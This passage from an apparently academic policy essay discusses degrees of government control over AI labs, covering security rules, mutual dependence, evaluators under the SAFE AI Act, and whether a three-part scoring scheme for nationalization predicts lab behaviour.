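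Employees can leave too, which the three dimensions don't capture. Belfield writes that protection against foreign spies might include windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, limits on foreign travel and intrusive questions about employees' private lives, and expects such rules to severely hurt recruitment and retention. A cleared lab could lose many of its best researchers to a less secure competitor unless the government imposed the same rules on every lab. Belfield doubts that labs would adopt them voluntarily.

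The contract lab and the military depend on each other if the military has no other supplier. The cleared lab depends more on the government than the government does on it, if officials can lend the machines to someone else. The licensed lab needs the regulator's permission, and the regulator needs the lab's help to understand what it is approving. Bell's panel found the same difficulty with research contractors in 1962. Government evaluators inside the labs, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce the problem if the agency could pay enough to keep them. A small government stake creates little dependence on either side, though it gives officials some interest in the share price.

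### Whether the labels predict anything

No one can predict from a score of (0, 0, 4) whether a lab's models will be safer, its research more secretive or its releases slower. Anderson's criticism of publicness research applies here too. The labels may also seem redundant, because anyone who knows enough about a lab to score it already knows about its contracts, shareholders and licenses.

The best reply is that separate scores show which dimension changed. *The Cairo Review*'s "Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?" (2026) warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A newspaper might use it for a 5% government stake, which would move a lab from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1), or for a licensing law, which would move the lab to (0, 0, 4) instead. The licensing law should worry someone who fears political interference much more than the stake does, but it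 would give the public no share of the profits.

This justifies the scores as a description, and a good description can help researchers make testable predictions. The older surveys of laboratories, for example, give some reason to expect a licensed lab to change its research before it changes its purchasing rules. The SAFE AI Act would allow a rough test, since researchers could use its 18-month delay to record how labs behaved before control increased. But the labs would probably start adapting as soon as the law passed. The law would also affect all the frontier labs at once, leaving only smaller AI companies for comparison.
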